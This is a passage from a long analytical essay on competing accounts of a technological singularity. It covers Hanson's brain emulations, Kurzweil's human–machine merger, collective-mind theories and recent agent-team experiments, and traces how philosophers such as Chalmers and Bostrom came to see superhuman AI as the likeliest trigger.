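In his review on Econlib, Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He wrote that hundreds of bottlenecks would slow such growth, including zoning laws, natural resources and any task that ems do badly and leave to slow humans. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answered in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out farming and industry. Obstacles delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that the first city or nation to overcome the obstacles to an em economy might quickly dominate the world. Caplan replied in a second post on Econlib that monthly doubling requires overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks". He thought one in a million was a generous estimate of its chances, even if ems arrived.

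One in a million seems far too low for something with two rough precedents. But Caplan is right about the pace. The change to farming took millennia and the change to industry took centuries, so people had time to remove the obstacles one after another. Ems would have a few years. A fast em could spend a subjective lifetime planning a power station in that time, but physical steps such as setting concrete would take as long as they do now.

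Caplan also doubted that ems would be much like ordinary people. He argued that investors would copy the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics who serve without complaint, and keep them as slaves. A month later he wrote on Econlib that he expected the public to treat ems "closer to the way we treat videogame characters". He thought threats would work on ems because they couldn't quit, citing Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson replied that slaves have rarely been very productive and that the most productive people today are far from docile. In *Caplan Debate Status* he added that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned must expect decent treatment as ems, unless somebody kills them against their will.

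Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged it 80 percent wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson redid the count and got 63 percent, or 31 percent without the disagreements about robot-like ems. But Hanson had allowed for something close to Caplan's view in his own IEEE Spectrum article. He wrote that if docile minds turned out to be the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few very docile people. The dispute matters a great deal for what life as an em would be like, but much less for what sets off the transition, since docile slaves can also multiply and undercut human wages.

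Alexander liked the book, but on Slate Star Codex he argued that ems wouldn't stay human for long. Employers could give them simulated stimulants without harming a body, or take control of their reward centres, until the workers thought only about the job. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that breaks, wandering thoughts and even love help people work well, so competition would largely preserve them. Hanson (2016) gave a more basic answer in a message to the Extropians' list, comparing the brain to "spaghetti object code" from which it would be very hard to extract a clean general-purpose mind. People who copy brains because they don't understand them can't easily redesign them. But Alexander had pointed out that researchers might overcome this ignorance by running trials on thousands of copies of the same mind and reloading any that died.

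Alexander's most damaging objection was that AI would probably arrive before uploads. If machines can already do the lawyer's work more cheaply, nobody will lend money to copy her. Hanson had informally asked experienced AI researchers how far their fields had moved toward human ability in twenty years, and they typically told him 5 to 10 percent of the way. At 5 percent every twenty years, reaching human ability would take 400 years. Alexander observed on Slate Star Codex that published surveys of AI researchers gave less than fifty years, and that Hanson didn't seem to have asked any neuroscientists about his own guess that ems would take a century. He added that engineers usually build a machine before they understand the biological version; cars, for example, don't have muscles. Hanson replied only that he claimed less expertise on how likely the scenario was. AI has since advanced much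 faster than his informal survey implied.

### No cleverer than before

Hanson called his transition a singularity, but in a different sense from Vinge's. In IEEE Spectrum he defined a singularity as "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", followed by dizzyingly rapid change. By that definition farming and industry were also singularities, though neither required a new kind of mind.

An em economy doesn't need superhuman intelligence either. Hanson wrote in the same article that a brain emulation "could merely do what that brain can already do", though perhaps faster, and his growth forecast doesn't depend on machines becoming more intelligent. When Hughes took him to be saying that uploads would be far more capable than humans, Hanson corrected him in their published debate, saying his main argument was that uploads would cost much less. Selection would make the average em about as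 exceptional as an Olympic gold medallist, but no em has to be cleverer than the person it came from.

A fast em fits Vinge's description of weak superhumanity, but speed plays a different role in the two accounts. Vinge's imaginary prisoner escapes because he thinks so fast. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that the speed of ems "should not much increase growth". The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so a thousand engineers at a thousand times human speed cost about as much as a million at normal speed, and do about as much work. Growth comes from making more workers, while their speed determines how much history they experience in a calendar year.

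So the em era would be a singularity in Vinge's sense only if weak superhumanity is enough, and even then it would lack the unpredictability that made him choose the word. Hanson thinks he can foresee what it would be like. He introduced the scenario in 1994 as an exception to the fog that hides most of the future, "more like a crack of dawn". His confidence depends on the point that separates him from Vinge, which is that ems are people. What economists and psychologists know about people should therefore still apply to them, at least until someone alters them as much as Alexander feared.

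Hanson's forecast also has a limit. He expected the era to end when somebody builds human-level AI at a competitive price or learns enough about the brain to merge or split minds, and he found it "particularly hard to project beyond this point". Uploading could then lead to Vinge's singularity by supplying the researchers who bring it about. This might take thousands of years as the ems experience time, but only a year or two for a human, counting from when the first ems start work.

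## Transcendence accounts: merging with machines and collective minds, 1955 to 2026

Hanson's ems remain separate people, and his forecast stops when someone learns to merge minds. Other writers make merging central to their accounts. In the inventor Ray Kurzweil's account, each person merges with machines and gains a much larger mind. For the priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and a group of researchers at Google, the network that connects people becomes the superhuman mind, even if its members stay much as they are.

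Merging with machines and forming a collective mind are both called transcendence, but either could happen without the other. A person living alone could have an artificial extension to her brain, and ordinary people with telephones could form a superhuman network.

### The law of accelerating returns

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and affects people so deeply, that it transforms human life irreversibly. Kurzweil expected this because of his "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for designing the next, so the more technology people have, the faster they improve it. In the simplest version, the rate of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, or dx/dt = kx, so the level doubles at regular intervals. Kurzweil estimated that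 the pace of basic innovation doubles every ten years, and the power of information technology about every year.

His claim that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000, follows from the ten-year figure. If each decade runs at twice the pace of the one before, the 2000s bring 20 years of progress, the 2010s bring 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the 2090s, for a total of 20,460. But nobody has a way to measure "a year of progress", so nobody can check whether the 2010s contained 40 of them.

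Kurzweil thinks the acceleration is much older than technology. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the last to create something new:

| Epoch | Where the information is |
|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | The structure of atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of neural activity |
| 4. Technology | Designs for hardware and software |
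| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Minds that are part biological and part machine |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere |

The singularity begins with the fifth epoch. In the sixth, intelligence spreads out from Earth and turns ordinary matter into computers.

His long-run evidence is a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. It plots how long ago each milestone happened against the time until the next one. On logarithmic scales, the points fall close to a straight line. Two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first complex cells, but only fourteen between the personal computer and the web.

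A line like this always leads to the date it is drawn. Suppose that milestones occurred 4 billion years ago, 2 billion years ago, 1 billion years ago and so on, with each gap half the age of the milestone before it. They form a perfectly straight line, and infinitely many of them pile up at the present. A similar chart drawn in 1900 would have shown them piling up in 1900. People also remember more about the recent past, and a list that includes the personal computer is unlikely to include every improvement in stone axes. Kurzweil answered that fifteen different lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, show the same trend. But their compilers were all looking back from roughly the same date, so agreement among the lists doesn't remove the bias.

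Kurzweil's data on computing are much better. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he reported that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the earlier book came out, after adjusting for inflation. That growth is very fast, but slower than he predicted. Computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months, whereas doubling every year would have multiplied it by about 260,000. He had also argued that the growth rate would rise because success attracts more money for research, but by his own figures the doubling time lengthened.

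Kurzweil also wrote in 2005 that technology was beginning to reach "the knee of the curve", and in 2024 that it had entered the steep part in the early 2020s. But steady doubling doesn't single out any decade, and where the curve seems to bend depends on the scale of the graph. Kurzweil grants that growth will stay finite and that a break will appear only to people who haven't enhanced their brains. He therefore needs something besides the curve to explain why people would notice a singularity in one decade rather than another.

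### What happens in 2045

In 2005 he explained it as the result of a series of inventions. He estimated that matching the functions of a human brain takes about 10^16 calculations a second, and that a thousand dollars would buy that much computing power by 2020. He expected brain scanners to improve until scientists understood how every region of the brain works, which would give them good software models of those regions by the mid-2020s. By 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test by holding a text conversation that nobody could tell from a human's.

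Nanobots, robots about the size of a blood cell, would then enter the brain through its capillaries and interact with the neurons. Kurzweil argued that the machine part of the mind would soon dominate, because it would at least double in power each year while the biological part stayed the same. If an implant initially adds 1 percent to a person's intelligence, it overtakes the biological part in seven years, and after seventeen it is more than a thousand times as large. (This treats intelligence as a quantity that one can add up like computer memory, which is far from obvious.)

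Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045, but his descriptions of it have varied. In *A singularity q + a*, an interview about the first book, Kurzweil (2005) said that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time of the interview. Later, as quoted in Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he said that humans would multiply their own effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with what they had created. By 2024 his figure for the extended human mind was "many millions-fold". The first description concerns machine intelligence, which could grow to any level without anyone having an implant, while the later two concern what happens to people.

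Critics have also questioned the choice of 2045. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, points out that the changes Kurzweil predicts for the early 2030s would already be profoundly disruptive, and that a billionfold surplus of hardware doesn't correspond to any particular event. The date also depends heavily on how fast computing grows. Forty doublings from 2005 would end in 2045 at one a year, but in 2058 at one every sixteen months. Kurzweil nevertheless wrote in 2024 that "we have kept on schedule". His case is stronger for AI than for hardware, since human-level AI by 2029 no longer sounds eccentric, as it did in 2005.

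Kurzweil also drops most of the unpredictability that made Vinge choose the word "singularity". He thinks people can already make meaningful statements about what lies beyond it, and that their improving minds will keep up with the change. His whole account depends on a very good connection between brains and computers.

### A thousand electrodes

Kurzweil predicted in 2024 that simple brain–computer interfaces would affect daily life within a decade much as smartphones do. He also predicted that in the 2030s people would connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud, which would let them add layers of artificial neurons.

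In 2026 the leading devices are still medical implants, and they mostly read signals from the brain. Neuralink, a company co-founded by Elon Musk, puts 1,024 electrodes into the area that controls movement, so a paralysed person can move a cursor by intending to. It implanted its first human patient in January 2024, and two years later it reported 21 people in its trials. According to the company, its first patient could control a cursor at about 8 bits a second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. This was a huge gain for him, but a healthy person would still do better with a mouse. In 1993 Vinge thought a link of 100 bits a second might be feasible.

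Speech implants have improved quickly. In *A High-Performance Speech Neuroprosthesis* (2023), Francis Willett and colleagues turned the attempted speech of a woman with the nerve disease ALS into text at 62 words a minute, with about one word in four wrong. A year later another team reported more than 97 percent accuracy with a different patient, at about half the speed. Both implants were much slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 160 words a minute.

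Writing information into the brain is harder. Cochlear implants deliver sound, and experimental devices have produced a rough sense of touch, but no device adds anything that could be called extra thinking. No one has nanobots in their capillaries either, although Kurzweil had expected nanotechnology to mature in the 2020s.

The number of neurons that scientists can record from grows exponentially, but slowly. Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011), in *How Advances in Neural Recording Affect Data Analysis*, found that it had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million takes ten doublings, or seventy years, and a million is only about one in every 86,000 neurons in a human brain. A new method, such as nanobots, could beat the trend.

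More electrodes might also not help much. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister (2025), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimated that human behaviour, from typing to playing video games, conveys only about 10 bits a second, though the senses take in vastly more. If the bottleneck is inside the brain, adding electrodes won't remove it. A merger would then require changing how people think, which is much harder than connecting them to a faster computer.

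### Does superhuman AI have to come first?

Kurzweil could reply that clever machines will solve these problems, since he forecasts that self-improving AI and mature nanotechnology will arrive together in the 2030s. But one could then object that the merger can't be the trigger if it requires superhuman AI.

Kurzweil's own words support the objection. In the 2005 interview, he described the intimate merger of people with their technology, but when asked whether that was the singularity, he called it "just the precursor". The singularity would come when machine intelligence, with access to its own design, improved itself too fast for unenhanced humans to follow, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The later book puts the merger at the centre but hardly changes the order of events. Passing the Turing test in 2029 takes humanity into the fifth epoch, and Kurzweil expects a machine that can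 pass it to be already far better than the best humans in most fields. By Good's standard, the trigger would therefore come years before anyone's neocortex was connected to the cloud.

Kurzweil's best answer to the objection that the merger depends on a separate AI is that future machines will "be human, even if they are not biological", because they come from human civilisation and build on human designs. But even if we call the machines human, the sequence still begins with one that outperforms everyone without a brain implant, and those people would have good reason to care about its goals.

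The case for the merger is stronger without his schedule. In principle, the artificial part doesn't have to be a mind. A single region of the cortex can't write a novel or design a computer, but it adds to what a person can do. If engineers learned to build extra regions that were useless on their own, enhanced people could be the first superhuman minds, as in Vinge's interface route.

The usefulness of a brain interface depends on what it connects to. A link to an encyclopaedia saves a few seconds over using a phone, while a link to a machine that can do original physics would help much more, but that machine would have to exist already. Artificial cortex would avoid this problem only if people learned to extend a brain before they learned to build a complete machine mind. AI has advanced much faster than neural implants, so the opposite order looks far more likely. The objection succeeds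 against Kurzweil's forecast, but merger remains a possible trigger only if progress in AI stops short of a complete machine mind.

### Teilhard's thinking layer

The collective account began without computers at its centre. Teilhard was a French Jesuit and palaeontologist whose superiors in the Church refused to let him publish his main work. *The Phenomenon of Man* came out in 1955, a few months after he died. His argument goes roughly like this:

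1. Matter has an inner, conscious side, which grows richer as matter becomes more complex.
2. With human beings, evolution produced minds that could reflect on themselves. Their thoughts and relationships now cover the Earth in a new layer, the **noosphere**, on top of the layer of living things.
3. The Earth is round and finite, so a growing humanity can't keep spreading out. Travel and communication press people together, and they begin to think and do research collectively.
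4. The process converges on the **Omega Point**, a supreme centre of consciousness in which minds unite without losing their individuality.

In later essays, Teilhard wrote that radio, television and the first electronic computers were helping to tie the noosphere together. But he expected the convergence to take an immense time. He identified Omega, its end point, with God, who draws evolution forward, so it wasn't something for engineers to build. His account therefore has no trigger, unless one counts the moment when humanity filled the planet.

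The biologist Peter Medawar attacked the book in a famous 1961 review in *Mind*, complaining that Teilhard used scientific words such as "energy" and "tension" as loose metaphors and then drew conclusions as if he had been doing science. Medawar was right about the first and last steps, for which Teilhard has no evidence that a non-believer would accept. The third step is an ordinary claim about population and communication, and later writers could keep it without the theology.

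### A brain made of links

Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the network of people, computers and other technology the **global brain**. He compares the links between web pages to the synapses between neurons, which tend to grow stronger when the neurons fire together. In 1996, he and his colleague Johan Bollen proposed that the web could learn in the same way if links grew stronger whenever people used them.

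They tried this on a small scale with 150 common English nouns, each on its own page, and random links between them. Visitors chose whichever linked word seemed most closely related to the current one. Three rules then adjusted the network. Following a link strengthened it. If a visitor went from A to B and then to C, the network also strengthened a direct link from A to C. A step from A to B also slightly strengthened the link back from B to A. Related words gradually clustered, although no visitor had planned this.

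The experiment shows how a network can store something that none of its users intended to put there. This is a very modest kind of learning, since the visitors already knew which words belonged together. The experiment doesn't show that a network can solve problems that its users can't. The system also learns whatever its rules reward. Search engines and social networks later adjusted to billions of clicks, and some became very good at keeping people clicking.

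Heylighen has also argued directly against superhuman AI as the trigger. *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) maintains that intelligence depends on constant, rich interaction with the world, so a program improving itself in isolation would make no progress. In his view, superhuman intelligence could emerge only across a self-organising network of people and machines. The argument works against an isolated AI but is much weaker against one with access to the internet, laboratories and millions of users, and developers have shown little interest in isolating their systems.

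### Earlier explosions

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, by Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) of Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team, is the newest version of the collective account. It cites neither Teilhard nor Heylighen but reaches a similar conclusion. Its publication in *Science* has given the collective account more standing.

They argue that the familiar picture of one huge mind improving itself "is almost certainly wrong". In their view, earlier intelligence explosions came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language allowed knowledge to accumulate across generations. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved part of this social intelligence into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand the economy he was helping to run, and they conclude that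 the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

AI would be the next step. Developers train language models on the written record of human discussion, and people now work with them in mixed teams. An AI agent, a program that pursues a task over many steps, can copy itself, give each copy part of a problem and combine the results. The authors imagine each copy doing the same when it gets stuck, and the whole group disbanding once the problem is solved. They expect eight billion humans to interact with hundreds of billions and eventually trillions of agents.

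The historical argument is strongest for writing and institutions because, as Hanson had told Vinge, progress sped up enormously while brains did not. It fits primates much less well, because the cited theory holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains, which are an upgrade to the individual. Even the link with group size is disputed. Alex DeCasien and colleagues (2017), in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality*, compared more than 140 species and found that a primate's diet predicts its brain size better than its social life does. Human ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size before writing existed. Better brains and better societies seem to have driven each other, so the record doesn't show that the next explosion must be social.

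The paper also predicts that a plural explosion will keep humans "in the loop". But if there are a trillion agents, eight billion people make up less than 1 percent of the society. The paper proposes institutions with fixed roles, like judge and jury in a courtroom, in which some AI systems check others. This may be a good idea whatever triggers a singularity, but it doesn't follow from the claim that intelligence is social, because a society can also push some of its members aside.

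### Arguments inside a single model

For present-day evidence, the essay relies on an experiment that two of its authors helped run. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the long chain of working that reasoning models write out before they answer resembles an argument among several people.

The researchers gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and four ordinary ones. Another AI model then checked their working for four conversational habits: asking and answering questions, changing perspective, setting perspectives against each other, and reconciling them. The researchers compared each reasoning model with a related ordinary model on the same problems, controlling for the length of the working. DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely than DeepSeek-V3 to ask and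 answer its own questions, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. The habits were also more common on harder problems.

To check the AI judge, the researchers gave it transcripts of 1,196 human debates without the speakers' names. Its estimates of the number of speakers correlated at 0.86 with the real number. This shows that the judge can count speakers when there are several, but one program writes every word of a model's reasoning, and the test doesn't establish that this reasoning contains more than one speaker.

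The researchers next tried to change the habits directly. They searched a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to something recognisable. They picked one that becomes active on expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then tested the model on 1,024 number puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, which can be solved as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

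This is the most impressive result, but people working alone also say "oh!" when they notice a mistake. Strengthening the feature made the model check its answers much more often, and that, rather than anything social, might explain the gain. The researchers' statistical model attributes only about a fifth of the effect to checking and three similar habits, which is evidence against this explanation but doesn't establish the social one. In a broader test, randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 percentage points more than randomly chosen features of other kinds, so most of the gain of nearly 28 points is specific to one hand-picked feature.

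In a final set of tests, the researchers trained models of 3 billion parameters on the puzzles and rewarded them only for correct, properly formatted answers. One model went from almost no correct answers to about 58 percent, and it began to question and contradict itself more. The researchers also first trained some models on examples of dialogue and others on monologues about the same problems. After 40 steps of the reward training, the dialogue group in one model family had reached 38 percent and the monologue group 28 percent. In another family, the scores were 40 and 18 percent after 150 steps. But a model without this initial training eventually caught up with the dialogue group in the first family.

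Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments used small models on simple tasks, and they decline to say whether the models' reasoning is a real discussion or one mind imitating a discussion. In the bolder *Science* essay, Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of frontier reasoning models on hard problems. But the study manipulated only the small models, and its evidence for the large ones is a correlation. At most, it shows that a back-and-forth style helps some models to reason, which is very little evidence about whether billions of separate agents would set off an intelligence explosion.

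### Does adding minds help?

Experiments with separate agents are closer to the question, with mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, by an unrelated team (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and organisation, using the same tools and computing budgets. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8 percent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depends on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse. Teams also tended to do worse on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45 percent of the time. If that pattern holds, teams will offer less benefit as models improve.

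In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) suspected that teams of AI agents often outperform single agents only because they use more computing. They gave single agents and five kinds of team the same allowance of tokens, the small chunks of text that models produce, and asked questions that require connecting several facts in sequence. With 500 tokens, single agents answered an average of 39 percent correctly and the best teams 38 percent. Teams had the advantage mainly at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

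Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let C be all the information a single agent has, M the messages that members of a team pass on, and Y the right answer. The messages are made from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does, or in symbols I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M), and each handover can lose some. This is consistent with the findings about societies of thought, but rather awkward for Evans and colleagues, because it suggests that if a debate helps, it should stay inside a single model.

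But the theorem assumes that one agent can take in and use everything relevant. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent can't, for example because the material is too long or too noisy. No individual could hold all of modern biology in mind, which is why biology has departments and journals. A collective can also use more computing than any one member, and the amount available to a civilisation isn't fixed. These experiments cast doubt on the idea that more agents automatically means more intelligence, but they don't test the scale at which large societies are supposed to outperform individuals.

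### Why companies haven't exploded

At that scale, the collective account faces Damien Sullivan's objection to Vinge that companies already outdo any single mind. States have done so for centuries. Such groups are already what Bostrom later called collective superintelligences, or at least a weaker form of them. If networks of minds can trigger an intelligence explosion, it is hard to see why earlier ones, such as the East India Company, did not.

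Evans and colleagues could accept the examples, since they already count language and writing as intelligence explosions. Hanson's growth figures give this view some support, because new forms of social organisation came with the great speed-up in growth from hunting to farming. But those explosions took thousands of years, so nobody living through them would have noticed. Such an explosion could be a singularity in Hanson's sense, but it lacks Good's loop.

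A more promising reply is that human members hold companies back, because they communicate slowly and can't be copied as Hanson's ems could. Doubling the staff from 1,000 to 2,000 also quadruples the number of possible working relationships, from about half a million to two million, so managers spend much of their time keeping people informed. Machines have fewer of these problems. Kurzweil pointed out in 2005 that a million machines could merge into one and then separate again. A company of AI agents could copy its best worker in minutes, try a new form of organisation the same day and keep it if it worked better than the old one.

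This reply explains why a society of agents might take off when the East India Company did not, but the explanation depends on what the members are. People have been growing more closely connected since the telegraph, so the new element would be workers that are about as capable as people and can be copied at will. The trigger would then still be AI, though not the single superhuman machine that Good described. As with Hanson's ems, no agent would need to be cleverer than a person, provided there were enough of them and they could organise themselves well.

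None of these writers specifies how many would be enough, or how well organised they would have to be. Evans and colleagues even say that the explosion is in a sense "already here". A useful test would be whether a network can improve its own organisation in a way that lets it make the next improvement faster. The experiments with agent teams haven't tested this, because people designed the teams and gave them no chance to redesign themselves.

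## How superhuman AI became the standard answer, 2007 to 2014, and its critics

By 2007, writers were using "singularity" for Kurzweil's merger of humans and machines, Vinge's limit on predicting the future, and Good's runaway self-improvement by machines, and they often defended one of these ideas with evidence for another. Over the next seven years, several people distinguished these ideas and stated the premises of each. By 2014, most of the serious discussion was about AI. This shift was partly due to arguments, but it also owed more than one might expect to how people defined "singularity".

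### Three schools and nine meanings

In an essay for MIRI (2007), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (at that time the Singularity Institute), Yudkowsky complained that people kept mashing separate ideas into "Singularity paste". He distinguished three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes well beyond it:

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
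| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so people who judge by their own past expect too little change | Change follows smooth curves, so one can date new technologies fairly precisely |
| Event horizon (Vinge) | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, which will make the future different in kind | Only an equally clever mind can predict a superhuman one, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
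| Intelligence explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence closes a loop | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, and progress races to superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Suppose someone forecasts the year 2099 by extending the trend in computer chips past the arrival of superhuman AI. The event-horizon view rules out any such forecast, because the outcome depends on what smarter minds will do. The explosion view implies that the forecast is far too slow, because it assumes chips will keep improving at the pace of human engineers. The explosion view also conflicts with the event-horizon view, since "superintelligence will arrive quickly" is itself a prediction about what those minds will do.

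Yudkowsky was sorting ideas of what a singularity is, and his scheme includes little about what would trigger one. His own example of the self-improvement loop was a group of people with brain–computer interfaces who use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. According to LessWrong, genetically altered humans might also start an intelligence explosion.

Anders Sandberg, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, listed nine meanings in *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009). Besides Yudkowsky's three, they included the mere arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis caused by too much complexity, and the moment when progress is fastest and starts to slow. He thought that few people, if any, believed in the ninth, infinite progress in a finite time. He added that a singularity might happen inside one small group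 or across the whole economy, and on the timescale of computers or of history.

Sandberg then collected the models behind these meanings. In one of the simplest, which has no feedback loop, machine ability starts very low and rises by the same amount every year, while human ability stays the same. For decades people notice little change, because they can barely tell a very weak machine from a slightly better one. Then machines cross the fairly narrow range of human ability and keep improving at the same rate, which looks to people like a sudden leap. In this model superhuman AI could trigger a great change even if no machine ever designed another.

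Sandberg gave no reason in his survey to prefer AI to uploads. He concluded that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once minds can be copied, and he named AI and brain emulation as two ways to reach that point. He was more critical of the collective accounts of Teilhard and Heylighen, which he found largely qualitative. He pointed out that without a detailed model of the parts, the transition to a higher organism is undefined. This probably made the collective accounts less persuasive in a debate where people increasingly wanted explicit premises.

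### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, supplied the premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is a system as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
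2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each step also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to make other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers thought the most likely obstacles were unwillingness and deliberate prevention. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat more than one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

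He offered two arguments for premise 1. The first was that the brain is a machine, people will learn to emulate it, and the emulation will behave intelligently. The second was that blind evolution produced intelligence, so people, who can plan, should be able to do it faster. The second argument is weak because intelligent beings can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. Its success here might have taken enormous luck, so it doesn't show that intelligence is easy to produce.

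Carl Shulman and Bostrom raised this point in one of 26 commentaries on the paper. Chalmers answered the commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*, where he decided to rely mainly on emulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. The first step of the best-known philosophical argument for superhuman AI therefore depends mainly on uploading being feasible.

Premise 3 is a tidier version of Good's argument. If the first AI+ is, for example, 10 percent better than its human designers, and each machine can make a successor 10 percent better than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. This assumes that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the **proportionality thesis**. He recognised that the thesis could fail if the gains shrink from one machine to the next,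 which is the gap in Good's argument.

His evidence for the thesis was thin. He observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than an average person, yet Turing's efforts led to the computer and the average person's to nothing of importance. In his reply, Chalmers wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may turn largely on proportionality, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators had focused on it. (By his count about fifteen of the 26 papers favoured the singularity or were sympathetic to it, and ten were sceptical.)

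### Methods that can be extended

AI and uploading differ at premise 2. Chalmers defended this premise using the concept of an **extendible method**, a way of making intelligent systems that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent ones. Human reproduction makes human-level intelligence but isn't extendible because, as Chalmers remarked, getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

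Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution all seem extendible. A programmer can revise a program, and a laboratory can improve a learning algorithm or run it for longer. Chalmers doubted that anyone would write an AI directly. The New Atlantis reported that in one of his talks he called simulated evolution the most plausible way to create one. Developers have since made most of their progress with machine learning, which was also on his list. It has proved very extendible, since for years they got better models largely by using more data and computing power.

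By contrast, correcting the mistakes in a poor brain emulation only makes it more like the person who was scanned. Once it matches her, engineers have no mistakes left to correct, and it is no more intelligent than she is. Chalmers concluded that emulation would not lead to AI+ on its own and that some other method would have to supplement it.

This conclusion depends on Chalmers's stipulation that speed doesn't count as intelligence, so an upload that thinks a thousand times faster than its original is no more intelligent. If speed did count, emulation would be extendible, because every faster computer would give a better mind. Vinge called a mind that is only faster weakly superhuman, and Hanson's economy grows explosively without any improvement in minds. Extendibility therefore gives a good reason to think that uploads alone would not produce Good's explosion, but no reason to think that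 they couldn't set off a singularity of Hanson's kind.

Uploads might also start Good's kind indirectly. Like Hanson, Chalmers thought that fast emulations could do the necessary research, and he added that engineers could alter emulated brains and experiment on them to learn how thinking works. Premise 2 requires only an extendible method or a method that soon leads to one. If uploads found the extendible method, it would be as reasonable to call the first upload the trigger as the machine their research produced.

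Chalmers treated intelligence amplification similarly. He thought enhanced people might find further enhancements, but that slow neurons and the layout of the brain would eventually hold them back, so he expected anything with a biological core to be at best the first stage of an explosion. He then stipulated that people with brain implants count as artificial. In his terms, an upload is an AI, and someone with a good enough implant is an AI+. Readers who hear that philosophers expect AI to set off the singularity may not realise that "AI" can include uploads and people with implants.

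He wanted these human-based systems to come first because they would probably keep human values, but he thought it unrealistic to hold back all other AI research until they existed.

### Bostrom's five paths

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012) still listed robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology alongside AI in *Singularity Hypotheses* as technologies that might lead to a singularity. Two years later, Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) did more than any other work to focus researchers and journalists on AI, though Bostrom too began with five possible paths: AI, whole brain emulation, the biological improvement of human brains, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. This is Vinge's 1993 list with Hanson's uploads (whole brain emulation) added.

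Bostrom thought biological improvement was clearly feasible, above all by selecting embryos for genes associated with intelligence. But the children would take about twenty years to become scientists, and he expected even a long programme of selection to produce only weak forms of superintelligence. He thought brain interfaces were unlikely to produce superintelligence, because surgery is dangerous and a healthy person can get most of the benefit from an external computer. He expected networks and organisations to improve gradually and mostly help people make progress on the other paths.

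That left emulation as the serious competitor. Bostrom expected it to need better engineering, for scanning brains and running the models, but no great theoretical breakthrough, so he thought it would probably succeed eventually and people would see it coming. He found it much harder to judge how long AI would take. It might take a very long time, or one missing insight might complete it almost without warning.

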